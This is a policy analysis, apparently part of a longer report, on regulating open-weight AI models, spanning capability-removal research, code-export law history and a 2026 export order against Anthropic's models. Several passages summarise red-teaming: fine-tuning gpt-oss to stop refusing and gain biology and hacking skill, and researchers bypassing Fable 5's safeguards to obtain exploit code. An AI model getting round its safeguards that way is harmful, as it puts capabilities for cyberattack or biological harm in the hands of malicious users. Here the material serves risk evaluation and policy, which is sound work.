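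The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and separate blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. When the researchers deleted a block, the model did about as badly on that subject as one trained without the text. A single training run replaced five filtered ones. The method also handled poor labelling better than filtering did. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, ordinary filtering left the unlabelled risky text in the training data, while the blocks still absorbed much of it.

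The largest model had 5 billion weights, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The retraining test was also weak, since it used only about half a million tokens, one 600th as many as *Deep Ignorance* used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the missing ability, and they haven't yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

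### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as debugging it. Both involve reading the code, predicting how it will handle unusual input, and experimenting until something works. A developer can remove hacking tutorials from the training data, but removing everything that teaches these skills would leave a model that can't program, which few customers would want.

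The closest experiment at a larger scale used a harmless subject, the programming language Rust. Marosi and Antal removed 97 per cent of the documents about Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-weight model. On Rust tasks, 18 per cent of its answers compiled as valid programs, against 45 per cent for an unfiltered model. They then continued its training on ordinary, unfiltered text. After further training equal to 13 per cent of the original, 37 per cent of its answers compiled, against 41 per cent for the unfiltered model. It had closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms much sooner, with about 2 per cent of the text that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level.

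Only about one token in 450 of the ordinary text was Rust, so an attacker in this position wouldn't need to collect any special material. That is a bad sign for cybersecurity, because most of the text that teaches a model to hack is on the public web, mixed in with text that teaches it to program. O'Brien and colleagues hope that dangerous biology texts, by contrast, will be hard to assemble.

Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable subjects, using text from academic papers. Deleting the cybersecurity block made the model worse at predicting such papers but may have had little effect on its ability to break into a computer.

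Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger scale when it removed hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a lower hacking score at release does little to show how much retraining would restore the skill. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that scored near the bottom on a withheld skill, and tried to predict from the scores which model would need more retraining. They were right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. They were right 85 per cent of the time when they used an estimate based on how well a model of the same size and general progress performs when it has seen the missing examples.

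### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also measure how dangerous an attacker could make a model, instead of asking what the model lacks. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained the larger version of gpt-oss as that attacker would, using OpenAI's own best training methods.

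They first produced a version that almost never refused. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer expert questions, including questions about errors they had planted in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. They compared the results with other open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat.

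The retrained model improved considerably at biology but beat o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point. It was generally a little better than the other open models. It hardly improved at hacking and stayed below o3 on every hacking test. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources in gpt-oss's training data, with no visible effect. The model did about as well at biology as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made this cut, so halving the data is evidently less effective than removing nearly all of it.

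The hacking result was always likely to become outdated. Most of the model's failures came from managing time poorly, misusing tools and abandoning promising ideas, which had nothing to do with security. Developers work hard to fix these weaknesses because paying customers want them fixed. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a simulated attack on a company network, though in a different test.

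In comparing gpt-oss with other open models, OpenAI probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the existing danger, because it did not retrain its competitors' models. But it may have understated what gpt-oss could become, because it did not try restoring the filtered documents.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI made the decision by its own standards and without external oversight. An outside group, SecureBio, ran some of the biology tests but had no say over the release. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting a comparable evaluation.

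### What a regulator could require

A regulator can't tell from a file of weights what text the developer left out of the training data. It could demand the filtering records, but these would show the developer's effort rather than whether the filtering worked. It would do better to attack the model before release, or to have a laboratory such as AISI do so. The effort put into such attacks varies enormously across the published experiments.

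| Experiment | Largest model tested | Subject | Retraining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion weights | Virology | 0.5 million tokens | Resisted about as well as filtering |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Risky biology | 300 million tokens | Still resisted |
| Marosi and Antal | 7 billion | Rust programming | Up to 13% of original training | Nearly caught up |
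| Wallace and colleagues | About 120 billion | Biology, hacking | Budget of at least $1 million | Mostly below o3 |

Under the protocol, the developer would give the laboratory the weights while the model was still available only as an online service. The laboratory would test the model first as delivered, then with its refusals removed, after retraining on the dangerous subject, and after retraining with relevant documents in the prompt, since that last combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. The laboratory would also need to try several ways of retraining. *DETER* (2026), a study of another method for suppressing abilities during training, cites evidence that a stronger retraining set-up can sharply reduce the resistance that earlier tests reported. The test questions should stay secret, or developers will train for them. The eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the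 release of its weights would leave little time for all this testing.

A retraining budget set in tokens is easy to check but means little across models of different sizes, so money is probably the better unit. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 21.9 days of initial training on 6,144 accelerators, or about 3.2 million accelerator-hours, for Beam, an American open-weight model with 501 billion weights. If an attacker needed 13 per cent of those hours to restore most of a missing skill, as with Rust, retraining would cost around $2 million. This is a rough extrapolation from a much smaller model, but it suggests that OpenAI chose a sensible order of magnitude. The laboratory's budget should also cover data collection, which may be the larger expense in biology and close to nothing in cybersecurity.

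A test on this scale would be too expensive for a university or a small company. A rule could require it only for models that score highly on cheaper tests. Anthropic similarly calls for mandatory testing only of sufficiently capable models.

The hardest choice in setting a pass mark is what to compare the retrained model with. Reflection compared Beam mainly with other open models and judged that it added no material risk. On a test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, Beam came first of 13 open models with 61 per cent, but the next best scored 60.7 per cent, so by that standard the release changed almost nothing. However, each new model can score slightly higher than the last, and a regulator who looks only at the difference will approve every one. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem.

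A fixed mark avoids the problem but is hard to set. All 13 models beat the human experts' reference score of 31 per cent on that pathogen test, so a rule that required models to stay below the experts would have blocked all of them. But a high score on a quiz doesn't show that a model can help a novice do anything. Reflection also gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, half with Beam and half with Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. One person using K3 scored 56 and accounted for most of that group's total, so the trial was too small to show which model is safer. Larger trials of this kind, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, would be a better basis for a pass mark than a quiz, though they take longer and cost more.

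Current practice is far from the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Reflection, for example, removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training text but deferred filters for particular dangers until future models. A regulator could reasonably ask for more in biology, where removing dangerous text takes few resources and seems to leave the model's other abilities intact.

Choosing a pass mark would be harder for hacking. A retrained model's hacking ability will probably depend on how well it can program, so a strict mark would block the release of the best open programming models, including many that businesses use for ordinary work, while a lenient one would allow the release of models that an attacker could restore to nearly full strength for a fraction of their training cost.

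## Encryption software and gun files as earlier bans on publishing code

If developers can't make a file safe to publish, a government can try to stop them from publishing it. The United States has tried this with encryption software, mainly in the 1990s, and with designs for 3D-printed guns since 2013. Both kinds of file are far smaller than a large model's weights. The government gave up most of its control over encryption software but kept its control over the gun designs, and copies of both are still easy to find.

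### PGP and the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For a long time its main users were governments and armies. The US State Department put encryption software on its munitions list, along with tanks and radar, so anyone sending it abroad needed a licence. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

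In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. It soon spread over the internet to users abroad. In 1993 federal prosecutors began to investigate whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. People around the world were using PGP by the time prosecutors closed the case in January 1996. They did not charge Zimmermann, so no court ruled on whether he had broken the law.

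PGP's supporters also found a legal way to export the program, because the government did not restrict the export of printed books. In 1995 MIT Press published the code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and put the resulting program online from Norway.

### Karn's book and diskette

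In 1994, Philip Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department whether it controlled *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it. The department replied 18 days later that it did not. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified the diskette as a munition. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and then sued.

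Judge Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, rejected all of Karn's claims. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the department put on the munitions list, so Richey would not consider whether the diskette belonged there. He could still hear the First Amendment claim, and he assumed, without deciding, that the amendment's protection of speech covered the source code. He still upheld the rule. The government wanted to keep encryption from foreign targets and did not object to the ideas in the code, so the rule only had to pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a rule serve an important public interest and burden speech no more than that interest needs.

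Karn argued that the restriction was pointless because people abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and declined to review that policy. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, since Karn conceded that typing or scanning the code from the book took more time and effort. No higher court ruled on this reasoning. The rules changed while Karn was appealing, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

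### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself, because it left out an essential component, a hash function. His aim was partly political. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, and he wanted to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into encryption. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a plain-English version of it and his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

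Bernstein sued and won in the district court. Meanwhile, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept a licensing system. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling two to one. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that stops expression before publication. She gave three reasons. Cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The only test for refusing a licence was whether officials thought the export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. And applicants had no right to go to court and no firm deadline for an answer, because officials could refer an application to the President, who had no time limit.

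Fletcher called the holding narrow. She did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and she thought much software was surely not expressive. Her reasoning could also allow a licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt access to a judge. Judge Nelson dissented because he saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine, a tool that most people want for what it does. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but he would not have struck them down for everybody.

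The victory lasted less than five months. In September 1999, Chief Judge Hug ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) describes a settlement, while *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) reports that the court dropped the rehearing as moot. On either account the opinion is not binding, but campaigners and other judges have cited it ever since for the idea that code is speech.

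The next ruling stayed in force. It came in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the rules might prevent him from teaching foreign students. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without one, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled code.

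In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Junger v. Daley*, Judge Martin (2000) wrote that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to prove that the harm was real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. This test is stricter than Richey's because it would let a judge ask whether a ban still achieves anything once copies are abroad. Martin did not apply the test himself. He accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but found that the evidence did not settle whether it did in this case. He sent the case back to the lower court because the government had just changed the rules again.

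### How the encryption rules ended

The new rules, from January 2000, let people post encryption source code publicly without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Since 2021 the government has required this notice only for non-standard encryption, so most open-source programmers can ignore the controls.

No court forced this change. Richey had upheld the old rules, the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion against them, and Martin ruled three months after the government relaxed them. The lawsuits added pressure, and so did American software companies, which had complained for years that they could not sell strong encryption abroad while foreign competitors could. Online shopping and banking had also come to need encryption, so its ordinary uses were growing much faster than its military ones.

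### A posting ban that survived

In 2001, however, a court upheld a ban on posting code, under copyright law. Film studios encrypted DVDs to prevent copying, and a Norwegian teenager helped write DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits supplying tools for breaking such protection. Eight studios sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine had posted DeCSS online, and the trial judge ordered him to stop posting it or linking to it.

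The Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). As Krause summarises it, the judges treated both source code and object code as speech when one programmer passes them to another. But they applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law restricted DeCSS only because it could instruct a computer to unlock a DVD, an ability they held was not speech. A government can therefore keep a ban on publishing code even if a court rules that code is speech.

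Corley's side argued that an order would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. This troubled the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, but he thought that refusing an order on that ground would reward people for spreading illegal copies as fast as possible. The same reasoning could apply to a leaked or unlawfully published model, but such an order punishes the publisher without doing much about the copies.

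### Printed guns, from 2013 to 2021

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. The gun had no serial number, so the police could not trace it. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down while it decided whether the munitions list covered them. Defense Distributed complied, but by its own count people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies were on file-sharing sites.

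Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and the next year the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The majority reasoned that files posted in the meantime would stay online forever, so a temporary order would in effect be permanent. It did not decide the free speech question. The same reasoning could help a government defend a limit on publishing weights, because judges who allow publication during a lawsuit can't undo it afterwards.

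In June 2018 the Trump administration abruptly settled, agreeing to let the group publish and to pay almost $40,000 of the group's legal costs. Several states then sued the federal government in Seattle, and on 31 July a judge blocked the settlement, a day before the planned release. In November 2019 the same judge set aside the federal permission to publish, partly because officials had not adequately explained why they had changed their minds.

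In January 2020 the government tried a different approach, ordering that most civilian firearms be moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less strict controls. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2020) kept control of some gun files posted online, citing national security and foreign policy. The guns came under the Commerce Department's controls on 9 March 2020, but the files stayed on the munitions list because the states had sued again and won an order keeping them there.

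The Ninth Circuit lifted that order in April 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Part of Karn's case had failed for the same reason, but this time the bar worked against states that wanted a stricter rule. The Commerce Department took over jurisdiction of the files on 26 May, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021), and BIS (2021) told publishers to apply to the department for licences.

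### The exception for gun files

American export rules normally don't cover published information. Under the current text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, this "published exclusion" applies to software once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting it on an open website is enough. 15 CFR 734.7(c) makes an exception for certain gun files, which stay controlled even after someone posts them.

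The exception covers a file only if it meets several conditions:

- It is software or technology for producing a firearm that the Commerce Department controls, or the firearm's frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism).
- Somebody has made it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is in an electronic format such as G-code, a list of movements for a machine, or AMF, a format for 3D-printable shapes.
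- It is ready to go into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool and produce the frame, the receiver or the whole gun.

A book of gun drawings is therefore not controlled, and neither is a file for making only a magazine. As with Karn's diskette, control depends on how much work remains between the published material and a working product. The dividing line is not always clear. An AMF file describes a shape, which software must still convert into instructions for a particular printer, so a file can apparently be controlled even if it needs one easy step of conversion.

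The exception restricts exports of these files but does not ban the files outright. Posting one where people abroad can download it counts as an export and may require a licence, but giving it to an American inside the United States is not an export. A publisher can therefore comply by screening its visitors, as Defense Distributed has done since 2020. It sends files only to people who pass its checks, which exclude everyone outside the United States.

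The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for weights. A weight file is ready to run on a suitable computer, so it is closer to G-code than to a textbook.

### New Jersey's ban

New Jersey also restricts giving gun files to Americans. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing them for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and sold them by post on USB drives and memory cards for the next few months. In November the state made it a crime to distribute printable gun files "by any means" to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. The law covers files for magazines and other components as well as whole guns. In 2022 the state raised the offence from third to second degree, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme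 Court*. A second-degree crime normally carries five to ten years in prison.

Defense Distributed challenged the attorney general's letter and then the law. Courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for years over which should hear the case, and the company stayed out of New Jersey in the meantime. Its screening also excludes anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

A federal trial court in New Jersey dismissed the challenge in 2023, and the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026. In the appeals court's opinion, Judge Krause held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but that courts can't assume it does, and that purely functional code gets no protection. People who claim protection must show that the particular use of the code that the law restricts communicates ideas. Courts should consider the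 code's form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why.

Martin had compared source code with a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Krause rejected the comparison because performing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a purely mechanical task. She thought an aeronautical chart was a closer comparison. It conveys information, but courts have treated it as a technical product that people rely on, like a compass.

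Krause did not decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed's complaint listed many kinds of file, from printer-ready designs to plain text about gun laws, without explaining which ones the New Jersey law restricted or what they communicated. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these details, but it declined. It seems to have relied on the theory that all code is protected, which was risky. The dismissal also left open whether New Jersey's law would survive intermediate scrutiny if the files are speech.

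The company has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Its petition, Defense Distributed (2026), argues that appeals courts now disagree about whether code needs "additional indicia of expressiveness" before the First Amendment covers it. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but filed its opposition on 25 November after the court requested a response. As of early December, the court's docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), showed no decision on whether to hear the case.

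### What happened to the files and the people

| File | What the law did | Who faced legal action | What happened to the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Required an export licence until the rules of 2000 | Zimmermann, investigated for three years but never charged | Spread worldwide during the investigation |
| Code by Bernstein and Junger, and Karn's diskette | Required an export licence until the rules of 2000 | None of the three faced charges; all sued the government | The government never controlled Karn's printed version |
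| DeCSS | Banned Corley from posting or linking to it | Corley, sued; its Norwegian co-author, prosecuted and acquitted | Stayed online elsewhere |
| Liberator and later gun files | Federal control since 2013; a crime in New Jersey since 2018 | Defense Distributed, threatened with legal action | Moved to file-sharing sites within days |

These measures deterred people who published under their own names and had something to lose, but they didn't remove any file from circulation. In Bernstein's case, one academic declared that officials had found him in violation for posting an encryption program, and Junger declared that he had held back work for fear of the rules. Fletcher also cited a report in which software companies said they had good reason to keep any complaints about the licensing system private, because they were effectively at the mercy of the officials who ran it.

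Copyright law had a similar effect on security researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a professor who had broken the protection on digital music, faced threats of liability if he presented his findings. Prosecutors also charged Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, with supplying a tool the Act prohibits. They later dropped the charges, and a jury acquitted his employer. Both men were much easier to find than an anonymous uploader, though neither was running a piracy business.

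The encryption rules had their largest effect on commercial products. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, sold a version with strong encryption in the United States and exported a weaker one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by trying them on a network of computers. Foreigners could have used PGP for their email, but most people used whatever encryption came with their browser. The controls therefore kept strong encryption from many ordinary users abroad, but not from anyone who looked for it.

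That success left a lasting security weakness. Browsers and websites kept supporting the weak export keys for compatibility. In 2015, 15 years after the rules stopped requiring those keys, researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites use them.

### How far the comparison with weights goes

Open-weight models most resemble these earlier cases in how easily they are copied. PGP, DeCSS and the Liberator all spread beyond their publishers' control within days or weeks, as LLaMA did in 2023. Foreign publishers also limited what American law could do. European volunteers released PGP from Norway, DeCSS originated in Norway, and in 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from China.

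Unlike encryption source code, a large model's weights are too big for anyone to get around an export rule by printing them in a book. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion four-bit weights, and one printed character can represent four bits, so at 3,000 characters a page a printout would take more than 900 million pages. But size does little to stop weights from spreading over the internet.

Weights are also much harder to read than source code. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, prints the source code of a toy model next to its weights. A beginning Python programmer can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it by computer. Bernstein and Junger won because programmers read source code, so their cases don't settle whether weights count as speech.

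A more practical difference is that a large model costs more to replace than an encryption program. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, so suppressing any one program achieved little. Few developers can afford to train a large model, so a release ban that all of them obeyed could deny people a capability, which the encryption rules never could. But one developer outside the ban would defeat it, and in 2026 there were several.

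Running a large model also costs more than running PGP. PGP worked on an ordinary home computer, so once someone had a copy, there was no other company the government could regulate to enforce a limit. With a model as large as K3, the government could still regulate the companies that supply computing power. A model small enough to run on a laptop is like PGP in this respect, so a government that wanted to keep it from spreading would have to act before anyone published it.

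## The 2025 export rule on model weights and the 2026 order to Anthropic

American officials would probably use export law to stop a model before its release, because it already covers software and they can tighten it without asking Congress. The Commerce Department has applied export law to AI models twice. In January 2025 it issued a rule on the weights of the most powerful closed models, and dropped it four months later. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two new models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide within hours. Neither measure restricted an open-weight model, but the department could build on either.

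### What counts as an export

The department's export bureau, BIS, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which define an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States. The item can be a file, so an American laboratory that emails weights to a partner in Toronto has exported them.

A transfer within the United States can also count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the "deemed export" rule, under which anyone who releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. An engineer in San Francisco who gives controlled weights to a French colleague on a work visa has legally exported them to France.

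Apart from certain gun files, the published exclusion exempts anything freely available to the public from these rules, including most open-weight releases. Oddly, if BIS controlled a model's weights, the email to Toronto would need a licence, but on the usual reading the laboratory could post the same weights publicly without one.

### What the Export Control Reform Act allows

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can add a category of items to its control list, which binds everyone, or send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement as soon as it arrives. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July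 2026 that BIS doesn't need their formal agreement to send a letter (S&P Global, 2026).

Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasoning was arbitrary. 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts the Act's export functions from both the comment process and this kind of court review. A company that receives a letter therefore can't ask a judge to overturn it merely because the evidence was weak. It can still argue that BIS went beyond the Act or violated the Constitution, but those arguments are harder to win. A company that ignores the letter while it sues risks criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

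The Act covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so BIS has to show that what it wants to stop is one of these. Congress also wrote in the Act's statement of policy that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when the item is widely available elsewhere. A court probably wouldn't overturn a rule because of that sentence, but it applies especially to open-weight models, since the strongest ones come from China.

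### The Diffusion Rule and category 4E091

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule, appeared on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights, under a new control list entry, 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, which matters because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code.

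The entry applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand accelerators, each doing two quadrillion useful operations a second, would need about 58 days to do that many. BIS chose computing power because it considered this a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, including allies, unless an exception applied.

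The entry did not cover open-weight models, whatever their size. Its wording, quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, excluded any weights "published" in the sense of the general exclusion. The rule also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had passed the threshold. This made sense because a foreign government gains little by obtaining a closed model when it can download a better one.

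BIS justified the new controls as necessary for national security and foreign policy (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). Its website also spoke of cultivating "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*). *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that a system meant to slow China's AI development left most open-source work unrestricted. This exclusion seemed a smaller drawback in January 2025 than it does now. Closed models had historically been more advanced than open ones (King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*), so BIS could protect the leading models without restricting open release.

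The exemption for weaker closed models would have weakened the rule considerably by 2026. At the lag Raschka measured in December, each new closed model would have become exempt about three months after release, when an open model overtook it. BIS would also have had to decide which of two models was more powerful, and the answer can depend on the test, as it did for Kimi K3.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said it would formalize the rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement. More than a year later, Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on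 Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, still described 4E091 as a category that BIS was not enforcing, which does not mean that BIS had repealed it. Either way, the administration had given up the obvious way to control model weights before it decided to restrict a model.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Amazon's report on these findings reached the government.

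The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that this included the company's own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a German student in Boston. Anthropic suspended both models for everybody because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

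The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. Later tests in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) support the second point. Every model tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a line of open-weight models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they concern a single report, so they don't settle whether the safeguards had other weaknesses. But if the results are right, the order withheld a capability that foreigners could already get from a Chinese model.

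Kessler told the congressional hearing that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", and pointed to the department's testing centre, CAISI, for the analysis. Several lawmakers were still unhappy with the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic made a similar complaint, although it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process.

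On 26 June the department dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, 19 days after shutting it down. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what the company had changed to address access by foreign nationals, the subject of the order.

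### Whether using a model is an export

Nobody outside Anthropic received a copy of the models, because the weights stayed on machines the company controlled. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export law is hard to apply here because it developed around separate transfers, whereas a hosted model is a continuously available service.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the government's reading is a considerable stretch. "Releasing" technology means revealing it. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release either. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A person chatting with Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its design.

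The possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat with a model a release of technology. The department could argue that wide access to the service gradually gives away the technology, because foreign laboratories can distil a model they can only query, as Anthropic itself has repeatedly accused Chinese companies of doing. But the regulations already deal with a similar risk. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it, slowly and imperfectly, to something like the original source code.

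Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, based on the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for, among other things, developing or using a controlled item, and some items for carrying out cyberattacks are controlled. An answer that explained how to build one could therefore be technology, and the user plainly receives it. This seems to be the government's best argument, but it supports controlling particular answers, and the letter named the two models without listing any dangerous outputs. To justify a ban on all foreign use, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

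The letter's legal citations also fit the order poorly. One regulation it cited, § 744.22, concerns military intelligence in a fixed set of countries such as Russia and China, yet the order applied equally to a Canadian accountant. Its other basis, a section of the Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security, is broader and may be safer. Rozenshtein also points out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill suggests that existing law does not already cover them, but this is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt.

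Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights do have access to the technology itself, and even critics of the order accept that this is probably a release. Barring these engineers could exclude some of the people best able to repair the fault that worried the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, warn that such a ban would deny most engineers at American laboratories access to their own models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, as many of those staff will be citizens or permanent residents.

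Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that access is not a release. Because the government settled quickly with Anthropic, it did not have to rely on its theory for long. Also in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after officials asked it to, without sending a letter.

### The same order after a download

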